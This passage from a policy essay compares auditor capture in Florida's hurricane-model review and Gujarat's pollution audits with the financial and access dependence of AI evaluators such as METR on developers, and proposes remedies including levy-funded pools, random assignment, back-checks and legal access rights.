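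In 2007, the experts in Florida's review objected to RMS's five-year model, and RMS withdrew it. This is some evidence that the industry had not captured the review, although keeping out one company's model helps its competitors. The objection could also fit capture by elected officials who wanted lower premiums. The governor, the attorney general and the Chief Financial Officer oversee the State Board of Administration, which appoints the Commission's chair each year and approves its budget. However, the Commission later accepted the public model despite its high loss estimates, which counts against this explanation.

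A better test would look at questions on which all the modeling companies want the same thing, such as how much they must disclose. The companies have plenty of opportunity to influence the answers. Committees revise the standards in informal workshops, which are open to companies and the public and don't need a quorum. The chair must ask everyone present for input, and the Commission considers a consensus among all participants desirable. By the time the members vote, they have usually settled most disagreements.

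The companies know which requirements are practical, so excluding them would be a mistake. But they can afford to send specialists to every workshop, and most homeowners can't. The 2025 revision is mixed evidence of the companies' influence. Its new standard on AI in hurricane models requires no public disclosures, which probably suits them, but the revision also gave them three more standards to meet. The Commission keeps transcripts of its public meetings, so a researcher could count how often it adopted suggestions from the companies and from everyone else.

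### What AI evaluators depend on

Some of the main AI evaluators don't rely on developers for their income. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has relied mainly on donations. At least through 2025, it didn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it did accept free access to their models and computing credits. But commercial evaluators, such as the consulting firm Accenture, normally earn their income from clients' fees.

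New laws could increase the financial pressure on evaluators. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, with safeguards such as licensing or a ban on fees that depend on the result. But Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, and a ban on such fees doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator that knows a harsh report could lose it next year's work.

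For now, developers have more influence over evaluators through access than through money. METR has a team inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI is a four-month pilot. An evaluator that loses this access has to go back to testing the finished product from outside. It might also lose donors and researchers drawn by the chance to see confidential evidence.

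This hasn't stopped METR from criticizing several claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic still gave it closer access later in the year. That is encouraging, but a developer that expects a bad review may never invite anyone. Readers also can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decides not to make. A right of veto, like the one Anthropic had over METR's October review, can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing.

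Many evaluators have worked for developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write the October review, previously worked at OpenAI, as did AVERI's Miles Brundage. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute. Their experience helps them recognize a weak test or a misleading answer. Wanting a future job at a developer is probably a bigger risk than having had one. Evaluators can disclose an old job and sell any shares, but few people disclose that they want to work for the company they are reviewing.

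### Possible remedies

Governments could copy Gujarat's central pool by charging large AI developers a levy and paying evaluators from it. The cost would be small. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took a little over half a person-year of work. Even at $400,000 per person-year, that work would cost about $210,000, or roughly 0.04% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois's audit law covers.

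A fixed fee still rewards an evaluator for doing as little as possible, so regulators would also need back-checks. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the AI model, or reread some of the transcripts. These checks would work well for confirming how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but less well for a conclusion that catastrophic risk is "low", because nobody can measure that risk the way an engineering college measures pollution in wastewater. For such judgments, the second team could read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion.

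Having a regulator assign evaluators would remove the reward for leniency. Suppose one of four qualified evaluators is too lenient. A developer that can choose will pick that one every time, but a random draw will select it only a quarter of the time. The assignment should be random because developers can lobby an official who makes the choice. However, AI has far fewer evaluators than the 34 audit firms in the second year of the Gujarat study, and only one or two may have the right skills for a test involving, say, biological weapons.

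Accreditation would help keep out unqualified evaluators, but it wouldn't make the qualified ones honest. Gujarat's auditors were already accredited when they filed their false reports. Accreditation is more useful if back-checks can identify evaluators who should lose it.

Rotation failed there too, because an auditor known for leniency could still expect another plant to hire it when the three-year limit forced a change. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors, but that the country didn't adopt it. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a complicated client takes time to understand. That probably applies to AI developers, since an evaluator might spend its first few weeks learning how the company's systems work. A regulator could assign an evaluator for three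 years and then draw another at random.

A legal right of access would do the most to reduce AI evaluators' dependence on developers, because a company could no longer shut out a critic. The European Commission already has this power under the AI Act. The right should belong to the evaluator that the regulator assigns, because a developer that only had to admit some qualified evaluator could choose a friendly one. Evaluators would still benefit from a good relationship with the company, since the law can't make employees volunteer what they know.
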